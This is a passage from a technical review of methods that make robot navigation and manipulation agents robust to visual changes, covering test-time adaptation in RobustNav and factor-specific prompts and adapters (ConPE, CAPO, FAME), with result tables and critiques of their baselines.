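All of these methods require researchers to guess in advance which changes the agent will meet. Hansen and colleagues proposed letting the agent keep learning in the new environment instead. An agent usually has no reward signal there, so their method uses a side task whose correct answers the agent can work out by itself.

They tested two such tasks. In action prediction, the network receives two successive images and predicts which action the agent took between them. In rotation prediction, the software rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle.

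The policy and the side task share an encoder. Before deployment, the network learns both together by minimising

$$J(\theta_a, \theta_e) + \alpha\, L(\theta_s, \theta_e)$$

where $J$ is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, $L$ is the error on the side task and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The weights $\theta_e$ belong to the encoder, $\theta_a$ to the part that chooses actions and $\theta_s$ to the part that solves the side task. After deployment, $J$ is no longer available, so the method reduces only $L$:

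$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta_e} L$$

with a small step size $\eta$. It updates $\theta_s$ in the same way and leaves $\theta_a$ unchanged. The hope is that an encoder that solves the side task again in dim light will also give the policy useful vectors again. Nothing guarantees this, because the encoder could improve at the side task while losing information that the policy needs.

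Adaptation through action prediction raised a simulated robot arm's success at pushing a cube from 48% to 76% when the cube's mass, size and friction, the position of the arm's mount and the speed of the hand all changed at once. Each of these changes alters how an action affects the next image, so predicting the action gives the encoder relevant training.

In all four new maze environments, adaptation lowered the score when it used action prediction and raised it when it used rotation prediction. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns little from action prediction in the maze because choosing among a few discrete actions is too easy, whereas the arm's actions can take any value within a range.

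### Adaptation in RobustNav

RobustNav's agents also choose from a few separate actions, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues found a similar pattern. They let PointNav agents adapt for about 166,000 steps, then measured success:

| Side task | No fault | Narrow view | Defocus blur | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Action prediction, before adapting | 98.5% | 45.7% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 20.4% |
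| Action prediction, after adapting | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Rotation prediction, before adapting | 98.7% | 45.0% | 32.2% | 67.1% | 23.5% |
| Rotation prediction, after adapting | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |

Adapting with action prediction lowered success in every condition. Success fell from 98.5% to 37.3% even without a fault, when there was no damage to correct, so the adaptation itself must have caused the drop. Two successive images usually show clearly whether the agent turned or moved ahead. The encoder may therefore keep enough information to tell these apart while losing details that the policy uses to avoid furniture. The part that chooses actions doesn't change, so it can't adjust to the encoder's new vectors.

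Rotation prediction gave better results. To recognise a turned image, the network has to learn how floors, walls and furniture normally fit together, which also helps with navigation. Under spatter, adaptation raised success from 23.5% to 61.1%, compared with 33.6% for the standard agent.

Under defocus blur, adaptation raised success from 32.2% to 79.2%, but most of this gain made up for a loss caused by training with the side task. The adapted agent ended only 3 points above the standard agent. With a cracked lens, training with the side task also lowered success, and adaptation lowered it further, to 22 points below the standard agent.

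Before adaptation, the standard agent, the one trained with augmentation and the two with side tasks all succeeded in 98% to 99% of episodes without a fault, but their success rates under defocus blur ranged from 32.2% to 83.4%. A test without faults therefore gives little indication of how well an agent will handle them. Each row appears to describe a single trained agent, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

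A robot's owner may not know in advance which fault will occur, so the average matters too. Averaged across these four faults, the standard agent succeeds in 58.5% of episodes, the agent that adapts with rotation prediction in 62.8% and the one trained with augmentation in 66.3%. Augmentation helps most with the narrow view and rotation prediction helps most with spatter, so combining them might work better than either alone, but the team didn't report testing this.

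### Fine-tuning with rewards

Further training with rewards in the faulty environments recovered much more. Over the same number of steps, the standard agent's success rate rose to 97.2% under defocus blur, 96.5% with a cracked lens and 91.8% under spatter, and averaged 89.6% over the four faults. The extra training was only about 0.2% of the original 75 million steps, so the agent didn't need to relearn navigation from scratch.

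The exception was the narrow view, where fine-tuning reached 72.9% and augmentation reached 71.7% without any training on that fault. The fine-tuned agent took more direct routes, though, with an SPL of 61.8% compared with 54.5%.

Fine-tuning isn't realistic for most robots because the reward depends on the walking distance to the target at every step, which the simulator can calculate but a robot in an unfamiliar home usually can't. Still, the comparison used the same number of steps and the same faults, so it shows that the problem with adaptation is mainly the quality of the learning signal.

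### Newer ways to adapt

Later methods try to make adaptation less likely to damage a working policy. *Seeing Through Uncertainty* (2024) presents FEP-Nav, which adjusts the network's normalization, a step that rescales each internal value $x$ using a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If a room is much darker than the training scenes, the values inside the network shift and the stored $\mu$ and $\sigma$ no longer match them. Correcting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ is a much smaller change than retraining the encoder on a side task. In tests with corrupted images, FEP-Nav did better than five other adaptation methods and ran fast enough for a moving robot. The simulated tests used Habitat, so the results aren't directly comparable with RobustNav's.

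*Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) adds a check after each update for agents that follow written instructions in unfamiliar buildings. The method keeps the original policy frozen and learns a small correction from how the view changes after each action. It then compares the correction with earlier experience and reverses it if that experience doesn't support it. A similar check might have prevented the collapse that action prediction caused in RobustNav, where nothing stopped harmful updates from accumulating.

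Other researchers have gone back to outside feedback. According to *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (2026), many adaptation methods for such agents update the policy at every step, often by making it more certain of its own choices. This is risky in navigation because an agent that becomes more certain of a wrong turn will get further off course. In the paper's method, a person gives feedback on selected routes and steps instead of judging every movement. This feedback supplies some of the information that RobustNav's fine-tuned agent got from rewards.

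## Separate learned modules for each kind of change

ConPE, CAPO and FAME each learn a small module for every domain factor, such as brightness or field of view, and then learn how much each module should contribute to the policy's input at a given moment. Data augmentation and domain randomization instead train one network to handle every change at once.

### What a visual prompt does

The modules in ConPE are visual prompts, a technique that *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022) introduced for vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. ConPE's version of CLIP cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 49 patches. A prompt adds eight more vectors of 768 numbers each. Every layer of the network updates each vector using all the others, so the prompt affects how the network processes the whole image. The network then outputs a single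 vector that encodes the image.

Training a prompt changes only the prompt's 8 × 768 = 6,144 parameters. The encoder's roughly 88 million parameters stay fixed, so training can't damage what CLIP learned from web images.

ConPE uses the same prompts for every image and adapts to the image only when it mixes the resulting encodings. Some newer methods instead use a small network to generate a different prompt for each image, according to the survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025).

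### Learning one prompt per factor

Choi and colleagues train the prompts on recordings of an expert, with ten episodes for each factor. The aim is to give two images similar encodings if they mean the same thing for the task, even if the factor has a different value in each. Matching images can be:

- an image and a recoloured copy of it
- two images in which the expert took the same action
- two images from nearby time steps.

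Pairing an image with a recoloured copy can train a prompt only for changes in colour. A different camera or step length changes the whole view, so images then have to be matched by the expert's behaviour or by timing.

To train a prompt $p$, the method takes a batch of image pairs in which only pair $k$ matches, and minimises

$$L(p) = -\log \frac{S\big(T(o_k, p),\, T(o'_k, p)\big)}{\sum_{i \neq k} S\big(T(o_i, p),\, T(o'_i, p)\big)} \qquad S(x, y) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \exp\left(\frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}\right)$$

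Here $o_i$ and $o'_i$ are the two images in pair $i$, and $T(o, p)$ is the encoding of image $o$ with prompt $p$. $S$ measures how similar two encodings are. The fraction inside the exponential is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. $\lambda$ is a constant that the researchers choose, but it cancels out in the printed formula because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Most contrastive losses put this constant inside the exponential, and the team's code may do the same.

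Suppose the matching pair and three non-matching pairs all start with a cosine similarity of 0.6, which gives a loss of 1.10. If training raises the matching pair to 0.9 and lowers the others to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.40. Without the non-matching pairs, the prompt could make matching images similar by giving every image the same encoding, which would be useless to the policy.

### Mixing the encodings

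A deployed agent isn't told which factors have changed. At every step, ConPE therefore computes the encoding of the current image without a prompt, $z_0$, and with each of the $n$ prompts, $z_1$ to $z_n$. The policy receives

$$Z = z_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \omega_i z_i$$

The weights $\omega_i$ come from an attention score multiplied by a cosine similarity:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\exp(u_i / \tau)}{\sum_{j} \exp(u_j / \tau)} \qquad u_i = \frac{z_0 \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\; g_i \qquad g_i = \frac{z_0 \cdot z_i}{\|z_0\|\,\|z_i\|}$$

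A small trained network computes the vector $k_i$ from $z_i$, and $d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The fraction $z_0 \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d}$ is the attention score, and $g_i$ is the cosine similarity between the plain and the prompted encoding. The weights add up to 1, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly they favour the highest $u_i$.

If two prompts both have an attention score of 2 but cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, and $\tau$ is 1, their weights are 0.69 and 0.31. Choi and colleagues include the cosine similarity because attention alone tends to produce weights that are hard to interpret. They take a high similarity to mean that the image fits the prompt's factor. But because the attention score is multiplied by the similarity, the order reverses if both attention scores are −2, and the less similar prompt gets the weight of 0.69.

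The policy and the attention network train together in the source domains, while the prompts stay fixed. Both learn by reinforcement learning in AI2-THOR and by imitating an expert in Meta-World. None of the networks learns after deployment, but the attention weights still change with each image.

Keeping $z_0$ in the sum preserves information that a prompt might remove. A hue prompt, for example, could make a red apple and a green one look alike. But if a dark room shifts $z_0$, the shift also reaches the policy. Adding encodings that stay stable makes the shift a smaller part of the total but doesn't remove it.

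ConPE also needs more computation than a plain encoder. Each prompt interacts with the image from the start, so the encoder has to process each image once per prompt and once without a prompt. With ten prompts, the encoder runs eleven times per step.

### ConPE's results

The main baseline is EmbCLIP, the frozen CLIP encoder without prompts. It was a strong baseline because *Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) had shown that this design led the RoboTHOR ObjectNav leaderboard by 20 points, without maps, depth images or side tasks. The table gives Choi and colleagues' success rates, averaged over three seeds.

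| Task | Method | Source domains | Seen target domains | Unseen target domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | ConPE | 96.3% | 83.3% | 79.7% |
| ObjectNav | EmbCLIP | 89.3% | 77.6% | 59.0% |
| PointNav | ConPE | 97.8% | 89.7% | 84.3% |
| PointNav | EmbCLIP | 95.3% | 84.5% | 77.4% |
| Reach | ConPE | 100% | 88.7% | 86.7% |
| Reach | EmbCLIP | 100% | 64.7% | 66.7% |
| Reach-Wall | ConPE | 100% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
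| Reach-Wall | EmbCLIP | 100% | 58.0% | 49.3% |

The Meta-World results are the easiest to interpret because both methods succeed every time in the source domains, so any difference between them must come from how they handle new conditions. In reach, EmbCLIP's success rate drops 33 percentage points in the unseen domains and ConPE's drops 13. In reach-wall, where the hand has to get around a wall to reach its target, ConPE does 18 points better than EmbCLIP but still fails in a third of the episodes.

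ConPE's advantage is smaller in PointNav, where the agent has GPS and a compass. In the unseen domains there, it beats EmbCLIP by 7 points and ATC by only 2.4, a gap that could be due to chance. ATC, which trains its own encoder by matching images from nearby time steps, does much worse than ConPE on the other three tasks. It succeeds in only 4% of reach-wall episodes in the unseen domains.

ConPE also reached about the same ObjectNav success as EmbCLIP with less than 60% as many training steps in the seen domains and less than half as many in the unseen ones. These figures don't include the expert recordings used to train the prompts.

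A team can add ConPE to an already trained policy. The policy stays fixed and only the attention network learns, using an extra prompt meant to bring out the features the policy needs. In Meta-World, this raised success under changed conditions from 16.8% to 73.7% in button-press and from 35.6% to 93.2% in door-open. Because the policy was fixed, the gain must come from the encodings. Most of these failures therefore came from misinterpreting the images, and the original policy could already produce the right movements.

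The results for individual factors are less consistent. ConPE does worse than EmbCLIP on two of the ten factors, which the paper does not name, although it should do better on all ten if every prompt worked as intended. The two losses might involve step length or turning angle, where a better encoding of each image may not be enough, or they might involve colour, which would be a more serious problem for the method.

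### What CAPO adds

CAPO differs from ConPE mainly in how it trains the prompts. It keeps ConPE's frozen CLIP encoder, eight-vector prompts and weighted sum. The weighting multiplies the same two scores as ConPE, attention and cosine similarity, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a new "dual-branch" mechanism.

The first is an extra prompt that CAPO aligns with text. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a bowl" into a vector, and the prompt learns to give images from an episode an encoding close to the vector for that episode's target. During this training, the method adds random noise to the image encoding to make the match less dependent on exact values. The result, $z_{\text{text}}$, skips the weighting and goes straight into the policy's input:

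$$Z = z_0 + z_{\text{text}} + \sum_{k} \alpha_k z_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ are the weights of the other prompts. The text prompt gets no weight of its own because the agent's target stays the same when the lighting or camera changes. Choi and colleagues had suggested using semantic knowledge from language models as a next step for ConPE, and CAPO does something similar with CLIP's text encoder.

The second difference is a new loss for the prompts that handle field of view, camera tilt, turning angle and step size. ConPE's loss pushes non-matching images apart, which is awkward when the match depends on the expert's action, because two almost identical views can require different actions. For example, the target may be just close enough to stop in one view and slightly too far away in the other. CAPO therefore only pulls matching images together, meaning those that show the same action at different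 times and under different settings.

With no non-matching images, the prompts could again give every image the same encoding. To avoid this, CAPO uses BYOL, an existing technique with two copies of a network. The first copy processes one image and tries to predict the second copy's output for the matching image. The loss is

$$\left\| \frac{q}{\|q\|} - \frac{t}{\|t\|} \right\|^2$$

where $q$ is the prediction and $t$ is the second copy's output. The second copy doesn't learn from this loss. After each update, its trainable numbers simply move 1% of the way towards those of the first. In practice this usually stops the encodings from becoming identical, although the formula itself doesn't rule it out.

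### CAPO's results and ablations

Zhang and colleagues trained CAPO's prompts on 1,468 expert episodes and its policy on 3 million steps in AI2-THOR. They also trained versions of CAPO that each left out one of the three losses. The table gives ObjectNav success rates.

| Method | Source domains | Seen target domains | Unseen target domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO | 97.9% | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| CAPO without the colour loss | 92.1% | 84.5% | 81.2% |
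| CAPO without the action loss | 89.8% | 83.1% | 78.2% |
| CAPO without the text loss | 87.4% | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| ConPE, rerun by the CAPO team | 96.1% | 83.3% | 80.5% |
| Frozen CLIP encoder | 86.5% | 77.7% | 59.8% |

CAPO is clearly better than the frozen encoder, but its lead over ConPE is less certain. In the unseen domains it leads ConPE by 5.9 points, and each method's results vary by about 6 points over only three seeds. The 7.6-point lead in the seen domains is somewhat stronger evidence.

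Most of CAPO's advantage over ConPE seems to come from the text prompt. Without it, CAPO does worse than ConPE in all three groups of domains, even though it still has the new action loss. In the source domains, for example, it reaches 87.4%, while ConPE reaches 96.1%. The action loss may be useful alongside the text prompt, but there is no sign that it improves on ConPE's training by itself.

Removing the action loss lowers success by about 8 points in every group of domains, including the source domains. Zhang and colleagues argue that this loss is essential for adapting to an agent that moves differently, but if so, removing it should do the most harm in unfamiliar domains. Removing the colour loss also has a similar effect in every group, lowering success by 5 to 6 points. Both losses may produce encodings that are better for navigation in general, although the four source domains also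 differ from one another, so some of the benefit there could still be robustness. Only the text loss matters more in the unseen domains, where removing it lowers success by 14 points rather than 10.

The text prompt might also encode information about the room. As described, its training links every image from an episode to the target, including images that don't show the target. Since all the training episodes take place in the same room, the prompt could partly encode which views tend to come before the bowl. That would help in this room under any lighting, but not in another kitchen or living room. Repeating the ablation in new rooms would show how much of the gain remains.

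### How many prompts to use

Choi and colleagues tested ConPE with 2 to 18 prompts, and Zhang and colleagues tested CAPO with 2 to 12. CAPO's success rate rose with the number of prompts up to ten, then fell at twelve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one prompt per factor is best.

The numbers don't quite support this. The paper lists ten factors, but one of its ten prompts is the text prompt, leaving nine for the factors. The test with twelve prompts also divided the field of view into narrower bands, so some prompts were trained on a smaller range. It is also unclear whether the smaller sets of prompts left out some factors or made each prompt cover several. If they left some out, the test shows that training on more kinds of change helps, but not that each kind needs its own prompt.

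CAPO is also sensitive to the amount of noise in the text training. Success in the unseen domains was 81.8% without noise, 86.4% with the chosen amount and 70.5% with three times as much. The paper reports these comparisons on the same domains as the main results and doesn't describe a separate group for choosing the settings. If the team chose the settings by looking at these scores, 86.4% is probably slightly too high.

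### FAME's adapters

FAME applies the same idea to a robot arm, but its modules come after the encoder. Each is an adapter, a small network that takes an image's encoding and returns a corrected version. The encoder therefore has to process each image only once, however many factors there are.

Training has three stages:

1. A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations in the standard Meta-World environment, using a frozen DINOv2 encoder.
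2. For each of five factors, a new adapter goes between the encoder and the policy. It learns from demonstrations in which only that factor changes, while the policy stays frozen.
3. The adapters stay frozen while a router and the policy learn from demonstrations with several changed factors.

In the second stage, only the adapter can reduce the policy's errors. In dim light, for example, the adapter has to turn the encoding into one that makes the standard policy produce the right action. ConPE instead trains its prompts on pairs of matching images, with no signal from the policy.

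The router is a network that sets the weight of each adapter:

$$f = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, A_k(f') \qquad w = \text{softmax}\big(G(f')\big)$$

Here $f'$ is the encoding from DINOv2, $A_k$ is the adapter for factor $k$, $G$ is the router and $f$ is the policy's input. The softmax function gives positive weights that add up to 1, as in ConPE. Unlike ConPE, FAME doesn't add the original encoding to the result.

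Zhang and colleagues argue that training separate adapters saves data. By their reasoning, if learning one factor takes $N$ demonstrations, learning all combinations of $K$ factors could take $N^K$, while learning the factors separately takes only $N \times K$. With 50 demonstrations per factor and five factors, that is 312.5 million demonstrations compared with 250. The larger number is far too high for ordinary training. In Factor World, 2,000 pick-place demonstrations were enough for a policy to handle new values of any of seven factors with little loss. FAME still needs some demonstrations of combined changes to train its router.

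### FAME's results

FAME succeeded in 54.2% of episodes, averaged over its nine tasks, compared with 20.1% for the best baseline, the diffusion policy with a ResNet encoder. The 34% improvement that the paper reports is the difference in percentage points. FAME succeeded 2.7 times as often as the baseline.

FAME had the highest average on all nine tasks, but its lead varied widely:

| Task | FAME | Best baseline on that task |
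|---|---|---|
| Door-unlock | 93.7% | 54.7% |
| Lever-pull | 84.0% | 26.3% |
| Peg-insert-side | 60.3% | 10.0% |
| Handle-pull | 57.0% | 26.0% |
| Sweep | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Coffee-pull | 28.0% | 22.7% |

The lead in coffee-pull could be due to chance, but the overall improvement is too large to depend on the choice of baseline. Even picking the best baseline for each task would give an average of only 25.4%.

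The team also tested a real robot arm that puts small parts into a drawer, using a new camera position, a new table texture or both. The arm succeeded in 42 of 60 trials with FAME, 21 with a DINOv2 policy and 20 with a ResNet policy. In the 15 trials where the parts also started in new places, FAME succeeded seven times, ResNet twice and DINOv2 never.

The real-robot experiment is limited evidence for separate adapters. Zhang and colleagues first trained a small network to imitate the encoder and adapters from the simulation, then trained it further on real demonstrations, so it had learned from simulated variations before it saw any real ones. The paper doesn't report giving the baselines the same preparation, and that difference could explain part of FAME's lead.

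### Whether the baselines had the same data

To show that separate modules help, a study has to compare them with another method that learned from the same varied data. Otherwise the extra data might explain the improvement.

In the ConPE study, every policy trained in the same four source domains, but some methods also used images from other domains to train prompts. EmbCLIP and the frozen-CLIP baseline in the CAPO study have no prompts to train, so they didn't use such images. The 20-point gap between ConPE and EmbCLIP therefore measures the combined effect of the prompts and the extra images.

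The comparison between ConPE and CAPO is fairer because both learned from varied recordings. But both use a separate prompt for each factor, so comparing them doesn't test whether that separation helps. A better test would train a single prompt on all the factors, with as many learned parameters as the ten separate prompts combined. If the single prompt did just as well, separating the factors would be unnecessary. The CAPO paper doesn't include this test. Its closest comparison replaces the learned weights with a plain average of all the prompted encodings, which does clearly worse. This suggests that the weighting is useful, but it doesn't test the separation, because each prompt had still learned its own factor.

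Another useful baseline would be a plain CLIP policy trained in all 34 source and seen domains. Zhang and colleagues argue that such domain randomization requires researchers to choose the ranges carefully and may produce a policy that does less well in any one environment. The first objection also applies to CAPO, whose designers had to choose the factors and their ranges. CAPO's baselines and ablations don't test the second objection.

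FAME may have had much more training data than its baselines. In the paper's test of different amounts of data, the baselines were trained on demonstrations with all five factors changed, and the paper reports using the same set in the main experiments. The baselines' training data therefore probably covered all five factors, but in only 50 demonstrations. FAME used those 50 plus its standard and single-factor recordings, at least 350 demonstrations in all.

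In the data test, FAME did better than the baselines at every size from 1 to 100 demonstrations, but these sizes count only demonstrations with combined changes. FAME's adapters had presumably already been trained on the single-factor recordings, so even the version with "one" demonstration used many more. Training the DINOv2 baseline on all 350 demonstrations would give a much better estimate of what the adapters contribute. Adding one large adapter, trained on the same pooled data, would show whether separating the adapters matters.

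### Changes that nobody listed

All three methods require the designer to list the factors before training. ConPE and CAPO draw their unseen domains from the same kinds of factor, so an "unseen" domain is only a new combination of factor values. A dirty or cracked lens would be unseen in a stronger sense, because no prompt was trained on it.

When such a fault occurs, the weights still add up to 1, so the method has to mix its existing prompts. The mixture might help if the fault resembles a listed factor, as smoke resembles low contrast. The text prompt could also help, since it learned to represent the target rather than to cancel a particular change. But the mixture could equally emphasise the wrong features. A team could test this with RobustNav's image faults, which already exist for AI2-THOR.

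Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the limit for CAPO. They write that its ability to adapt depends on the diversity of the source domains, and that it may do badly under extreme changes unlike anything its prompts have learned. They plan to let the prompts keep learning after deployment. Their own theoretical analysis leads to the same limit. It bounds how much worse the trained policy does than a policy with ideal encodings:

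$$R(\pi) - R^* \leq \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}}\right) + C \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\alpha} \left\| \sum_{k} \alpha_k z_k - (z^* - z_0) \right\| \right]$$

$R(\pi)$ is the expected loss of the trained policy and $R^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The first term on the right shrinks as the amount of training data $N$ grows. In the second term, $C$ is a constant, $z^*$ is the ideal encoding for the current conditions, and $z^* - z_0$ is the correction that the plain encoding $z_0$ needs. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible conditions.

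The second term is small only if some mixture of the prompted encodings comes close to the necessary correction. For a change unlike any listed factor, such a mixture may not exist, and more training data of the same kind won't create one. The formula also uses the best possible weights, while a real agent uses the weights its attention network produces.

CAPO's transfer to other robot bodies comes closest to testing an unlisted factor, because camera height wasn't among the ten, but the team gave no success rates for that transfer. The visualisations in the two prompt studies show that encodings made with the same prompt cluster together, well apart from those made with other prompts. Different prompts would probably produce separate clusters whatever they had learned, so this isn't evidence that the brightness prompt, for example, cancels only brightness.

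It is also unknown whether the modules would work in other rooms. ConPE and CAPO train their navigation prompts on images of a single room, so a brightness prompt may encode how that room looks when it is dark. Testing the same prompts in a second room would show whether they transfer, provided the policy was trained in that room so that an unfamiliar layout didn't affect the result.

For FAME, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a router transfers between tasks. They trained it on handle-pull, gave it images from peg-insert-side and found that it distributed its weights sensibly. They conclude that it had learned to recognise visual factors independently of the task. This is encouraging, because a team could then reuse one router for many tasks. But the test examined only the weights, not how often the robot succeeded with the transferred router. Zhang and colleagues also list the small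 scale of their real-world tests as a limitation, and plan to study more combinations and factors that are correlated with each other.
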